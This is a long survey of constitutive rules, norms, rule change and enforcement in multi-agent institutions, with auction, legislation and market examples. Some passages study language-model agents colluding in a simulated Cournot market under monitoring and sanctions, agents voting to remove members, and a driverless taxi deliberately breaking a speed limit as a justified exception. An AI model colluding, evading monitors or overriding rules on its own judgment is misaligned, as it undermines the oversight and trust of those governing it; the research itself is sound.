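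The accounts differ over what a counts-as rule does. For Jones and Sergot it guarantees a result, for Grossi and colleagues it places something in a category, and for Boella and van der Torre it adds to the facts the institution recognises. If classification means only that everything in one category also belongs to another, a raised hand counts as a raised hand, because every category includes itself. This becomes a nuisance when software has to keep physical events and institutional facts in separate records.

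Exceptions cause trouble for several of these logics. Suppose the house decides that a raised hand is not a bid if the buyer has run out of credit. Many logics let a designer add conditions to a rule without losing its result, so when Ana raises her hand with no credit, the original rule still makes it a bid, which contradicts the exception. Boella and van der Torre rank the rules and apply the preferred set that does not produce a contradiction. Criado and colleagues describe another solution, by Grossi and Dignum, in which X counts as Y only if this is consistent with everything else.

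### An auction in four-part rules

A program that runs an auction also has to track when a status begins and ends. De Brito, Hübner and Boissier address this in their Situated Artificial Institutions model, where a constitutive rule has four parts, *(x, y, t, m)*. The rule states that *x* counts as *y* once event *t* has happened and while condition *m* holds.

The model assigns statuses to agents, events and states. For example, an agent may count as the auctioneer, the utterance "I offer $100" as a bid, and the presence of more than 20 people in a room on Friday at 10 a.m. as a quorum. Since each status has a type, the software can reject a badly formed norm, such as one that names an event as the responsible agent. A designer can leave out *t*, *m* or *x*. Leaving out *x* creates a status that belongs to no particular thing in the environment.

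A simple rising-price auction might use these rules:

| *x* | counts as *y* | once *t* has happened | while *m* holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent | Bidder | The agent registers | The house has the agent's deposit |
| A bidder | Auction participant | The auctioneer opens the session | The session is open |
| An agent's raised hand | Bid | (none) | The agent is a bidder and the box is on sale |
| An agent | Leading bidder | The agent makes a bid | Nobody else has bid since |
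| The leading bidder | Winner | The hammer falls | The house has not cancelled the sale |
| The winner's transfer to the house | Payment | (none) | The transfer covers the price |

Ana registers for an auction and leaves a deposit, so she counts as a bidder. When she raises her hand at 20 euros, this counts as a bid and makes her the leading bidder. Ben, another bidder, raises his hand at 22 euros and takes the lead. Ana bids again at 24, the hammer falls, and she becomes the winner. A visitor who waves to a friend during the round does not make a bid, because the visitor is not a bidder.

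The norm that the winner must pay now applies to Ana, and a transfer from her account can fulfil it. If the auction house later accepts prices typed on a keypad, it only needs to add a rule that a typed number counts as a bid. In de Brito and colleagues' version of the auction, agents bid both by calling out numbers and by typing them.

Some of these statuses depend on others. In an example from De Brito and colleagues, an agent called Bob counts as a bidder and therefore as an auction participant. When the condition that makes Bob a bidder ends, he loses both statuses. In the table, a bidder who takes back the deposit stops being a participant immediately, even though the session is still open.

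This can create loopholes. In the table, the status of winner depends on being the leading bidder, so Ana remains the winner if she withdraws her deposit after the hammer falls. If the designer had instead required the winner to be a bidder throughout, Ana could stop being the winner by asking for her deposit back, and under de Brito and colleagues' model her obligation to pay would lapse too. The designer has to decide which later events should undo a status, and a formula with only X, Y and C has no separate place to record that decision.

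The model does not allow several events to count jointly as one institutional event, which de Brito and colleagues leave for future work. An auction house where a bid consists of a raised hand followed by a nod from the auctioneer would need a workaround, such as recording the raised hand as a state. De Brito and colleagues have published an interpreter for the rules, but the paper demonstrates the model with a worked example and does not measure its performance.

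### Power and permission in InstAL

InstAL, a language from the University of Bath, separates events in the world from events in the institution. Padget, Elakehal and colleagues (2016) describe two main kinds of rule in *InstAL*. A generation rule connects an observed event, such as a raised hand, with an institutional event, such as a bid. A consequence rule then adds facts to the institution's state or removes them. For example, Ana's bid might add the fact that she leads the auction and remove the fact that Ben does. A fact normally remains until another event removes it.

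An InstAL rule has the form "*x* generates *y* if *z*". In an example from the lecture by De Vos, who helped develop the language, an observed sale generates an institutional sale if the seller has the goods and the buyer has the money. The institutional sale then generates requests for the seller to hand over the goods and for the buyer to pay. A program translates these rules into a logic-programming language and adds the condition that the institutional event occurs only if the current state includes the power for it.

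Another rule in the example may cause a problem, because it creates the contract directly from the observed sale and its translation checks neither the assets nor the power. As printed, the code would give a contract to a seller with nothing to sell, even though the institutional sale never took place. Making the contract depend on the institutional sale would fix this. In general, when a design uses constitutive rules, later rules have to refer to the institutional event, or the check has no effect on them.

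In InstAL, power and permission are separate facts. Power determines whether an act has an institutional effect. Permission, in De Vos's definition, is the ability to carry out an action without sanction. If an agent lacks the power for an institutional event, nothing changes in the institution. If an event occurs without permission, InstAL generates a violation event. The auction could include all four combinations:

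| | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **With power to bid** | Ana, a registered buyer, raises her hand. Her bid stands. | A seller's friend, registered as a buyer but forbidden to push up the price, raises a hand. The bid stands and InstAL records a violation. |
| **Without power to bid** | A visitor waves to a friend. There is no bid and no violation. | A trader whom the house has forbidden to signal during rounds raises a hand. There is no bid, but InstAL records a violation. |

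The priest who marries a couple against his church's orders belongs in the upper right cell. A system with only one flag for "allowed" could not represent his case, because it would have to treat the marriage as either void or unobjectionable. Separating power from permission also lets designers choose how to deal with the seller's friend. The house can remove the friend's power to bid, which makes the raised hand ineffective, or remove only the permission, which leaves the bid valid but punishable.

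InstAL tracks the institution's state, and Padget and colleagues leave the handling of violations, including any punishment, to the participants. By default, it treats any event without permission as prohibited, so a designer who forgets to grant a permission will see violations for innocent acts. If the designer forgets to grant a power, acts that look valid will have no institutional effect.

Sileno and colleagues break power down further, using examples from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The law may specify who qualifies to exercise a power, how they must exercise it, and what they may change with it. For a bid, these are the buyer's registration, the raised hand, and the boxes on sale that day. The distinction helps to explain why an attempted bid fails. An unregistered visitor fails the first requirement, a buyer who only nods fails the second, and a buyer who bids for a box already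 sold fails the third.

Powers can include the power to change the rules themselves. King, Dignum and Jonker imagine a monarch who enacts a law that all fences must be white. Parliament then repeals the monarch's power to make laws and backdates the repeal to before the enactment. The monarch's act no longer counts as having made a law, so the obligation to paint fences white disappears. Software that records only the current rules could not work this out, because it would also need a record of which power each rule came from. Herzig and colleagues' logic cannot represent such a repeal because it keeps all counts-as rules fixed, a limitation they acknowledge.

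### What kind of link is it?

Sileno and colleagues argue that neither a logical conditional nor a causal link fully captures constitutive rules. A conditional works well for "bicycles count as vehicles", because a bicycle is a vehicle for as long as it is a bicycle. Under the rule "raising a hand counts as making a bid", however, Ana's bid remains after she lowers her hand, which a simple conditional between her hand's position and the bid's existence would not explain.

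An extended form of Petri net, a diagram in which events move tokens between places, can represent how an action comes to count as an institutional fact. A token can stand for a fact that currently holds. When Ana raises her hand during an auction, the event produces a token for her bid, and that token remains when she lowers her hand.

Sileno and colleagues propose that institutional facts supervene on physical ones, meaning that the institutional facts can change only if something in the physical world has changed. They reject the claim that an action causes an institutional fact, because a cause and its effect belong to the same level of reality. A raised hand can cause a shadow on the wall, but a bid exists only at the institutional level. Philosophers also use supervenience to describe how minds relate to brains. It fits a painting's beauty too, which depends on the paint although the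 paint neither defines nor causes it.

Herzig and colleagues had already separated causation from "counts as" without appealing to supervenience. They follow the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who distinguished two ways of doing one thing by doing another. One is causal, as when Jack kills Joe by shooting him, and the other is conventional, as when a chess player wins by checkmating the opponent. Their logic has a separate symbol for each relation and a rule for combining them. If pressing a button causes a paddle to rise, and a buyer's raised paddle counts as a bid, then a buyer's pressing the button also counts as a bid. Their software agents can change physical facts directly but institutional facts only through a counts-as rule.

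The objection from Sileno and colleagues succeeds against a plain, timeless conditional but has much less force against the computable systems, although neither Herzig and colleagues nor de Brito and colleagues respond to it. The four-part rule separates the event that starts a status from the condition that maintains it, and InstAL lets an event create a fact that persists until another event ends it. Both still use conditionals, but these describe changes over time, so Ana's bid survives when she lowers her hand. Sileno and colleagues accept that conditionals can deal with such cases if they have suitable machinery for change.

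If institutional facts supervene on physical facts, they must depend on earlier events, or on some physical record of them, as well as the present scene. After Ana lowers her hand, the room may look exactly as it would have if she had never raised it, even though she has made a bid. Supervenience also does not specify which physical changes matter. Even if every new bid requires some physical change, an auction house still needs a rule to determine whether a cough is a bid.

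Sileno and colleagues also leave open how supervenience should accommodate the fact that people can change an institution's rules but not the laws of nature. Another difficulty is that institutions affect the behaviour on which they depend. Buyers learn the bidding rules and adapt to them, and the house may then revise the rules. Their provisional answer is that adaptation is slow, so the dependence runs mainly in one direction over short periods. Roversi defends the idea of constitutive rules but denies that they need a counts-as structure.

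### Agents and programs that use constitutive rules

In the systems described so far, the institution applies the constitutive rules. Criado and colleagues give the rules to the agents too, because an agent that does not want to bid needs to know that raising its hand counts as a bid. Their example is a selling assistant that works in several online markets, each with its own procedure for opening an auction or making a contract.

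The agent uses a rule in both directions. If it believes that another trader has raised a hand, it infers that the trader has bid. If it wants to make a bid itself, it derives a desire to raise its own hand. Because the agent may not have a clear view of the room, its beliefs and desires come in degrees between 0 and 1, and it can be fairly confident that someone has bid without being certain. The institution's record may differ from the agent's estimate, and that record determines whether there was a bid.

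Work on computational law makes the same separation. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, encodes legal rules as executable code, using a descendant of the input/output logic that Boella and van der Torre use. One constitutive rule makes a person who has signed a contract an employee, and a permission then lets employees enter the office. The program applies the two rules in sequence to derive the permission from the signature.

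Wiles also asked a January 2024 version of GPT-4 to translate four English legal statements into this form. For "Every man is obliged to run", the model wrote code that executed but labelled any person it received as a man. A separate constitutive rule should have defined what counts as a man. Because the model put the classification inside the norm, a legislature that changed the definition would have to edit every norm that mentioned men. Another statement required a secretary to write down a manager's duties. The model defined a label for managers but never used it, so the code also created duties for the secretaries of people who were not managers.

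The test used four statements, one session and a model that newer ones have long since surpassed, so it gives no error rate for current systems. It does show a mistake that is easy to miss, because the code for running men gives the right answer whenever the person is a man. A reviewer can catch the error by testing the rule on someone outside the category.

In the shared knowledge base described in *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems*, a text that passes review counts as validated knowledge. The system applies this rule by giving each contribution a status, which begins as "proposed", becomes "active" if the contribution passes review, and may later become "superseded". In the four-part form, passing review would be the event *t*, and remaining current would be the condition *m*. The change to "active" triggers notifications to agents subscribed to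 the topic.

In a test with 1,000 artificial texts, 262 were still only proposed. When the system ignored their status, 40 of its 189 notifications (21.2%) were about texts that had not passed review. With the status check, none were. Only a change to "active" can trigger these notifications, so this result confirms that the software applied its rule correctly. The test did not examine whether the reviewers had made good decisions. A false statement that passes review still counts as validated knowledge in this system, just as a bid made by mistake can still count as a bid.

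## How does a change of status switch obligations on and off?

When Ana wins an auction, she acquires a debt because a constitutive rule makes her the winner and a norm requires whoever is the winner to pay. De Brito and colleagues show how software can track this change by keeping two records. The constitutive state lists what currently counts as what, for example that Ana counts as the winner and a certain transfer counts as a payment. The normative state lists each agent's obligations and whether the agent has met them.

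Because the norms refer only to statuses, software has to compute the normative state from the constitutive state. It cannot record that Ana owes 24 euros until it has established that she is the winner. Anyone who can manipulate a status can therefore manipulate the obligations that depend on it.

### The life of one obligation

De Brito and colleagues borrow their norms from a 2013 model by Panagiotidi and colleagues, in which each norm has six parts. They illustrate it with a rule against crossing a red light:

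| Part | What it specifies | Red-light norm |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer (α) | Who must comply | An agent |
| Activation (*ca*) | What starts the obligation | The agent is driving |
| Maintenance (*cm*) | What must stay true in the meantime | The agent does not cross a red light |
| Deactivation (*cd*) | What ends the obligation | The agent is no longer driving |
| Repair (*cr*) | What makes up for a violation | The agent pays a fine |
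| Timeout (*ct*) | When it is too late for repair | Time 500 |

The norm is a template. When an agent starts driving, the software creates a norm instance, a copy with that agent's name filled in, so there are ten instances for ten drivers.

Suppose Carla starts driving at time 100, which makes her instance active. If she parks at time 200 without having crossed a red light, it becomes deactivated, meaning she has fulfilled her obligation. If she crosses a red light at time 150, it becomes violated. Paying the fine at time 300 would then deactivate it. If she still hasn't paid at time 500, it becomes failed, and no later payment can repair it. A violation takes precedence over a simultaneous ending, so if Carla crosses a red light and stops driving at the same moment, perhaps because she crashes, the instance becomes violated.

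A driver who never broke the rule and one who broke it and paid both end up with a deactivated instance. To treat repeat offenders differently, an institution therefore needs a history of violations as well as the current state.

The timeout limits only the time for repair, so a designer has to put any deadline for the original obligation in the maintenance condition. For Ana's debt, this condition could be that noon has not yet passed. If she pays before noon, the instance is deactivated. If she doesn't, the instance is violated, and she might repair the violation by paying the price plus a late fee before six o'clock.

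### What "a bidder is obliged to bid" leaves open

Even a short norm becomes ambiguous when it refers to statuses. De Brito and colleagues give the example "a bidder is obliged to bid". Many agents may count as bidders, any of them may stop being a bidder, and several different acts may count as a bid.

To keep track of the bidders, the software creates one instance of the norm for each of them. Each instance records the agent's name and the status that made the norm apply. An agent that becomes a bidder later gets its own instance if the activation condition holds then.

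An agent obliged to bid does not have to perform every act that counts as a bid. If bidders can either call out a number or type one, either is enough. But each bidder has to bid personally, so Ben's bid does not fulfil Ana's obligation. A norm can instead require a state of affairs. If the bidders had to ensure that the box has at least one bid, Ben's bid would fulfil the obligation for everyone.

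De Brito and colleagues give a larger example in which agents manage a flood or a similar crisis by placing objects on electronic tables. An agent that checks in at the fire brigade's table counts as a firefighter. When the town centre enters the emergency phase, it counts as an insecure zone, and each of the three firefighters present becomes obliged to evacuate it. One puts an object at a set position on the table and another sends a message. Both acts count as evacuating the centre, so both agents fulfil their obligations.

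The third firefighter does nothing. When the emergency ends, the centre no longer counts as insecure. This breaks the maintenance condition, so the third firefighter's instance of the norm becomes violated. The norm allows no repair and its timeout has already arrived, so under the model's rules the instance would next become failed.

The third firefighter is at fault even though two colleagues had already given the order. If the norm had required only that the centre be evacuated, one order could have satisfied it for all three, but two of them could then have left the work to the other. The designer has to decide whether it matters more that one order is enough or that each firefighter acts, and the model makes this decision explicit through the type of status the norm mentions.

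### Shedding a status to escape a debt

De Brito and colleagues' remaining answer is that an obligation lapses when the agent bound by it loses the relevant status. This makes sense for a firefighter who goes off duty, but much less sense for a debtor.

If an auction house makes the winner's debt depend on her remaining a bidder, Ana can escape it by withdrawing her deposit, even after missing the deadline. Suppose she misses the noon deadline, which violates her instance of the obligation and adds a late fee, and then withdraws the deposit at one o'clock. Under the model's definitions, losing a status deactivates violated instances as well as active ones, so she no longer owes the price or the fee. Her instance ends up in the same category as those of buyers who paid.

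The trick works at any time between her win and the final deadline at six. After that, her instance has failed, and no rule in the model moves an instance out of the failed category. AMELI's simpler bookkeeping does not have this loophole, because there only a payment removes the debt.

De Brito and colleagues acknowledge that other designs could keep obligations alive after a status ends, and they leave a deeper analysis of lost statuses to future work. But a designer can already close Ana's loophole within their model by defining a separate status of debtor, which an agent acquires when it wins an auction and keeps until the house receives payment. If the payment norm applies to debtors, withdrawing a deposit has no effect on it, and duties that belong to a job can still end when the agent leaves that job.

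### When an act counts as changing the rules

A change to the rules can switch obligations on or off for many agents at once. The same coupling of statuses and norms can help manage such changes. *A Normative Model to Adapt the Regulation Management of Multi-Agent Systems* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a JaCaMo prototype for a skateboard assembly line. Enforcement there normally involves detecting a problem, evaluating it and carrying out a response. When time is critical, a constitutive norm makes a bottleneck count as a requirement to drop the evaluation step. A regulative norm then obliges a supervising agent to make the change, though the agent might fail to do so, as with any obligation.

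*When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, by King, Dignum and Jonker, extends InstAL with constitutive rules of the form "A counts as modifying a rule in context C", so that an act can itself change the rules. For example, a majority vote in parliament can count as activating or deactivating a particular rule from a particular time in the past, present or future.

A change is valid if an active rule gives the act that effect in the current context and the results of the change are consistent with that context. An invalid change does not happen, so a failed attempt to legislate leaves the institution as it was.

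The simplest example has a government of two, Ada and Bertrand. If both vote for a change, it counts as a rule change as long as neither is a criminal. They vote for a rule that anyone found guilty of a crime becomes a criminal, and a court then finds Bertrand guilty. When they vote to repeal the rule, nothing changes, because Bertrand's criminal status has removed their power to change rules. The example contains no way to end that status, so the loss is permanent, even though the rule that led to it was passed by a valid vote. A designer could look for such traps before putting an institution into use.

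### Changes that reach into the past

Changing a rule retroactively cannot alter what people did, so Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems*, use two timelines. One tracks successive versions of the legal system, and the other tracks events as seen from within a single version. In their example, a law in force from 1 January sets a top tax rate of 50% for people who earn more than $100,000. On 15 February the legislature changes the rate to 30%. An employee above the threshold who files a return on 20 January faces the 50% rate, while one with the same income who files after 15 February faces 30%, because a different version of the law applies.

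Governatori and Rotolo also distinguish two ways to remove a norm. Annulment cancels the norm and all its past effects, whereas abrogation usually leaves past effects in place. If Ana incurred a late fee last week, she still owes it if the auction house abrogates the late-fee rule, but not if it annuls the rule.

King and colleagues use a similar pair of timelines. Each valid rule change starts a new version of the institution, and the software works through the events again from the beginning under the changed rules. They apply this to a simplified history of British tax law, involving a UK resident with a business partnership in Jersey:

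1. The original rule taxes UK residents in any partnership, so the resident owes tax.
2. The government replaces it retroactively with a rule that covers only partnerships in the UK. In the new version, the debt never arose.
3. The government taxes foreign partnerships again, but without creating past debts for people who had none in the previous version.
4. The government restores the original rule retroactively, and the old debt returns.

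King and colleagues add a condition based on the European Convention on Human Rights, which bars retroactive criminalisation. A rule change is now valid only if it creates no past tax obligation for someone who had none in the previous version. (This is a simplification, since owing tax is not a crime.) At step 4, the government tries to remove the third rule and bring back the first. The removal is valid because it creates no past debts, but the restoration would create them and is therefore invalid. This leaves the institution with no tax rule, an outcome nobody had voted for. A designer who wants a repeal and its replacement to succeed or fail together would need another mechanism to link them.

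In another case, a parliament votes to deactivate the rule that allows it to deactivate rules, with effect from before the vote. If the vote succeeded, parliament would have had no power to hold it. The philosopher Peter Suber studied such problems under the name "the paradox of self-amendment", which arises when a rule provides the authority for changing itself. He also invented Nomic, a game in which changing the rules is a move. Its first rule tells players to obey the rules, and *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) quotes his explanation that he included this rule so that players could amend it.

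King and colleagues avoid the paradox by letting each attempted rule change either succeed or fail. They look for histories that are consistent with the rule changes they contain, and prefer those in which more of the attempted changes succeed, starting with the earliest. Parliament's backdated vote fails because no consistent history includes it. A vote to give up the power from that moment on would create no contradiction. King and colleagues sketch a proof that at least one suitable history always exists, but there may be several. They treat a change as legal if it occurs in at least one of them, so software that needs a single answer may still have to choose one history.

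Retroactive changes can also revive an obligation. In a longer version of the fence-painting case, parliament passes the law, someone builds a fence, and the monarch then retroactively cancels the law. When parliament later retroactively removes the monarch's power to cancel laws, the obligation to paint the fence returns. In the latest version of the record, the duty has existed all along, even though the owner has done nothing since building the fence. The formalism can be used to establish that the duty exists, but whether to penalise the owner for not painting the fence while the law was cancelled is a separate decision.

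The 2016 paper leaves implementation to future work. Its formalism cannot express a rule that blocks all retroactive changes, such as the ban on retroactive laws in the United States Constitution, so a designer can only avoid granting the power to make such changes.

### When agents write the laws

King and colleagues let the validity of a change depend on its effects on the past, but not on what will actually happen in the future. Recent work with language models shows why future effects matter. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), groups of five agents managed a simulated fishery for up to 12 rounds and proposed laws as short Python programs. Software ran each proposal on a copy of the current state and rejected it if it had forbidden effects, such as creating money from nothing. A majority vote then enacted the law, which ran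 again in every later round. In this report's terms, a majority vote for a proposal that has passed the test run counts as a rule change.

These laws could also end an agent's membership of the group. In the main runs, the agents enacted 531 of their 2,171 proposals, but very few of the proposals to remove a named member. Previewing a law in a test run showed only its immediate effects. If a law would remove someone only when fish stocks fell below a certain level, and stocks were still above it, the preview showed no removal.

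Rehm tested the effect of this gap by taking one law from the simulation and changing when its removal clause would take effect. Votes in favour rose from 8% when the preview named the member who would be removed immediately to 55% when the removal lay in a later round. The difference persisted when voters saw the full source code, and most of them described the removal in their own words, so simple ignorance does not explain it. The eight models were mostly small or mid-sized ones that newer models have since overtaken, so the percentages may not carry over. But the gap in the preview comes from the test procedure and would remain with any model. To close it, the software would also have to run each proposed law on states that the group might later reach, including a shortage of fish.

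## Should a rule be impossible to break, or punished when broken?

An auction house has two ways to stop buyers from bidding beyond their credit. Its software can refuse any such bid, which is called regimentation, or it can let the bid stand, detect it and fine the buyer, which is called sanctioning. In InstAL's terms, a house that regiments the rule takes away the buyer's power to make the bid, while one that relies on sanctions takes away only the permission. Many authors use "enforcement" only for sanctioning, but here it covers both.

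### Three games of chess

In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* ("where there is law, there is punishment"), Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum use chess to compare making a rule impossible to break with punishing those who break it. An ordinary chess program does not let anyone move a rook diagonally. Another program might accept any move but have a software referee that catches and penalises every illegal one. The rules of chess are the same in both programs, but the second gives players more options. For example, a player could make an illegal move on purpose to distract the opponent, and accept the penalty. In a live match with a human referee, the player might escape punishment, so opponents have a reason to care how honest the player is.

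The paper groups AMELI with ordinary chess programs because a governor lets only permitted actions take effect. This is true of messages and movements between scenes, but not of debts, which AMELI only records.

The main advantage of regimentation is certainty. The institution doesn't have to detect violations, because none occur, and its designers don't have to know what would deter a particular agent. A refused bid has no effect, whether the agent that made it is faulty, dishonest or indifferent to punishment.

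Grossi and colleagues give two reasons for allowing violations. One is that preventing them can make ordinary business too cumbersome. A postal service could prevent the delivery of damaged goods by having the courier wait while the addressee opens each parcel and checks the contents. But every delivery would take longer, and someone would always have to be at home. If few parcels arrive damaged, it is cheaper to compensate the people who receive them.

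The other reason is that violations can be useful. The paper's better example is reputation: when players can break the rules, a clean record is some evidence that a player will follow them, and a tournament can admit only players who have one. Distracting an opponent with illegal moves is a poor example, since the opponent gains nothing from it.

A more pressing example comes from Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. A driverless taxi is carrying a passenger with a medical emergency through a 50 km/h zone. If software in the car regiments the speed limit, the passenger arrives late. If the limit is backed only by a fine, the taxi can speed and explain itself afterwards, and the authority can waive the fine. The paper distinguishes four kinds of deliberate violation, each calling for a different response:

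| Kind of violation | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | Impose the sanction and check whether monitoring needs to improve |
| Justified exception | A taxi speeds because its passenger is in danger | Record the violation and waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post images that a platform bans, to get the ban changed | Impose the sanction and log the protest as a reason to review the rule |
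| Trolling | A rich owner's car always speeds, to show that fines don't matter to the owner | Impose the sanction, ignore the case when reviewing the rule, and review the sanction |

A designer who foresaw medical emergencies could write an exception into the speed limiter. The case for punishing violations instead of preventing them therefore rests on situations that nobody foresaw. These become more common as the activity becomes more varied, so city traffic produces more of them than an auction, where agents have few possible moves. A drawback of the classification is that it depends on the reasons agents give, and a dishonest agent can invent an emergency. Slavkovik and colleagues require the authority to check each justification against the evidence, but they have not tested the scheme in a working system.

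Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007) objected in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* that existing systems relied mostly on constraints, which severely limited agents' autonomy. Members of the Barcelona group behind AMELI co-wrote the paper, which gives the criticism some weight. For a bidding program, lost autonomy matters only if it leads to worse results for the program's user. It matters more when people take part directly. Slavkovik and colleagues warn that rules are easier to make unbreakable in a digital environment than in a physical one, so operators may be tempted to remove people's ability to disobey, which would also remove forms of protest that societies have reason to protect.

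Some designs fall between preventing violations and punishing them. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe software that lets an act happen, checks the result and undoes the act if the result is forbidden. Suppose a rule forbids throwing a six with a die. Ordinary regimentation would have to ban all throws, because nobody can tell beforehand how the die will land. Software that checks afterwards can allow the throw and cancel it if it is a six. Databases already work this way when they reverse an update that conflicts with another one. The method works only if the software can reverse the act's effect, so it can cancel a bid but not a restaurant's serving of prawns.

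### Why duties are harder to regiment than bans

Software can regiment a ban, meaning make it impossible to break, by blocking the forbidden act. This doesn't work for a duty, because an agent breaks a duty by doing nothing, so there is no act to block. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre give the example of a duty to return a library book within two weeks. The library cannot make the borrower return the book, though it can refuse to lend another.

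Duties are also harder to monitor than bans. In the doctoral thesis *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Criado Pacheco explains that a ban on an action needs only a list of forbidden actions and a trigger that fires when one occurs. A duty to act needs a deadline or some other condition, because otherwise the agent would have to perform the action continuously. If there is a deadline, the software also needs a clock to prompt a check when it passes.

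The thesis divides regimentation into mediation, in which a trusted component controls access to messages and resources, and hard-wiring, which builds the norm into the agent. Hard-wiring could make an agent perform its duties automatically, but the operator of an open system has no access to the agents' code. Designers limited to mediation can work around this in several ways.

A ban can sometimes replace a duty. An online shop, for example, can refuse to send goods until the customer has authorised payment. Software still cannot make the customer pay, but the shop cannot lose the goods to someone who never pays. García-Camino and colleagues' ban on leaving the payment scene puts similar pressure on a buyer, though a buyer with no business elsewhere can stay there without paying.

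The institution can also perform the duty itself. The fish auction does so when it debits the buyer's bank account, and another market might take a deposit on entry and use it to settle unpaid bills. This works only for duties that the institution is able to perform, and only while it controls the necessary money or other resource. If a restaurant's agent has promised to collect a box of fish by noon, the auction house cannot collect it on the agent's behalf and can only impose a sanction if the agent misses the deadline.

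### Punishment needs rules of its own

An institution that relies on sanctions has to detect violations and respond to them. Grossi and colleagues treat both tasks as further norms, using an example based on organ transplants in Spain. A substantive norm forbids the national transplant organisation to use racial data when allocating organs. A check norm requires an inspecting authority to make random checks every two months, and a reaction norm requires a fine for a hospital if anyone has used such data. But inspectors may skip their checks and officials may fail to impose the fine, so these norms may need enforcement too.

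The paper sums up the process in a formula:

*Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S))*

The designer starts with *S*, the set of norms that the institution wants to put into effect, and removes those that the software will regiment, or make impossible to break. For the rest, the designer adds norms about checking for violations and reacting to them. The designer then has to implement this larger set in the same way. The process stops when the designer regiments everything at some level or accepts that violations at that level will go unpunished. Human institutions often accept unpunished violations, for example by treating a supreme court's rulings as final even if the court has broken a norm.

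Grossi and colleagues argue that software institutions need only one level of enforcement, because the designer also writes the enforcing programs and can expect them to work as intended. The designer's realistic choice is then between making a violation impossible and punishing it automatically. They acknowledge that this would change if an institution hired outside agents as enforcers. Using a language model as referee raises the same problem, because its developer cannot be certain that it will follow its instructions.

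Sanctions on software agents take two main forms. The institution can limit what an agent can do next, for example with a ban, or with a fine that leaves it less to spend. It can also act in the agent's place, by paying its bill from a deposit or changing its reputation score. A payment to the victim can both compensate them and deter the offender. Prison has no useful equivalent for software. Grossi and colleagues also dismissed probation, because they thought most agents would not recognise it as a warning. This was reasonable in 2007, but a language model can read a warning and change its plans.

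### How large does a sanction have to be?

If agents are purely self-interested, a sanction deters them when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain from the violation. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write this as:

*pS ≥ Δπ*

Here *p* is the chance that evidence of a violation leads to a sanction, *S* is the loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from breaking the rule. The condition does not require agents to care about the rule, only to respond to gains and losses.

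Their simulated market follows a model that the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. Two firms can each make products A and B. One makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, while the other makes A for $50 and B for $40. The price of each product is $100 minus half the number of units on sale.

When the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns $1,444 a round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. Prices rise from about $63 to $70 and each firm earns $1,800, so Δπ is about $356. The arrangement depends on both firms holding back, because either could earn another $200 in a single round by selling 20 units of its rival's product.

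The lightest fine in the experiment is 35% of a round's profit, or $630 for a firm that earns $1,800. By the formula, this fine deters collusion if the chance of being fined is at least 356/630, or about 56.5%.

However, the formula as published mixes two periods. It defines *p* as the chance of a sanction within a monitoring window, which may last several rounds, but Δπ as the gain from one round. If the window spans *L* rounds, the firm can collect the gain *L* times before any sanction arrives. The condition should then be *pS ≥ LΔπ*. Over five rounds, the gain is $1,778, which changes the answer considerably:

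| Sanction | Cost to the firm | Chance needed to offset one round's gain | Chance needed to offset five rounds' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 35% | $630 | 56% | Cannot offset it |
| Fine of 75% | $1,350 | 26% | Cannot offset it |
| Fine of 100% | $1,800 | 20% | 99% |
| Five rounds' suspension | $7,222 in lost competitive profit | 5% | 25% |

Five rounds is a realistic period for this experiment, because in the runs where the institution acted, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average. A firm that continues to collude may pay several fines, which raises *S*, but it keeps collecting the extra profit.

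Sanctions can also be too heavy. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre warn that an excessive penalty leaves the institution with no way to discourage further violations once an agent has committed one. The top fine in the Cournot market has this weakness because the firm keeps nothing in a round when the fine applies, however much it produces. Its only reasons to change its behavior are the prospect of later relief and the threat of suspension.

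### Three regimes in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes in a market taken from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues. In all three, each firm's prompt instructed it to maximise long-run profit and showed prices, quantities and profits from up to 30 earlier rounds. The firms could keep notes from one round to the next but could not exchange messages.

The ungoverned regime added nothing to this. The "constitutional" regime added a fixed text that prohibited collusion, market division and cutting output to raise prices. The text also mentioned that the firms' decisions might be monitored, but violations carried no penalty. In the "institutional" regime, firms instead received a notice that changed from round to round, and software imposed sanctions.

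The sanctions follow a governance graph, which is machine-readable and, like a scene in ISLANDER, consists of states and arcs. Here the states are the standings a firm can have, rather than the stages of a conversation, and the arcs are the permitted moves between them. Each run starts by publishing the graph in a file with the fine rates, waiting periods and other settings. Software attaches a hash of this file to every entry in the enforcement log, so an auditor can confirm which version of the rules applied.

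Two programs apply the graph. The Oracle uses fixed thresholds, without a language model, to detect signs of collusion. It checks whether firms change their quantities in the same direction at the same time, whether their quantities stay unusually similar, how much one firm dominates each product, and how much each firm specialises. When it finds enough evidence, it opens a case. The Controller then moves the firm to a new standing if the graph contains that move and any waiting period is over.

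The underlying norm obliges each firm to choose its quantities independently. The Oracle cannot observe whether a choice is independent, so it relies on the pattern of quantities the firms choose. In effect, the institution has a constitutive rule that sustained concentration and specialisation count as evidence of collusion.

The software used the sanctions and the rewards for recovery as follows across 90 runs:

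| Standing | Consequence | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A public notice, with no financial cost | 303 |
| Fined | Loss of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | 427 |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | 12 |
| Credited | Two consecutive rounds of recovery earn a credit, which can reduce the level of a fine | 30 granted, 24 spent |

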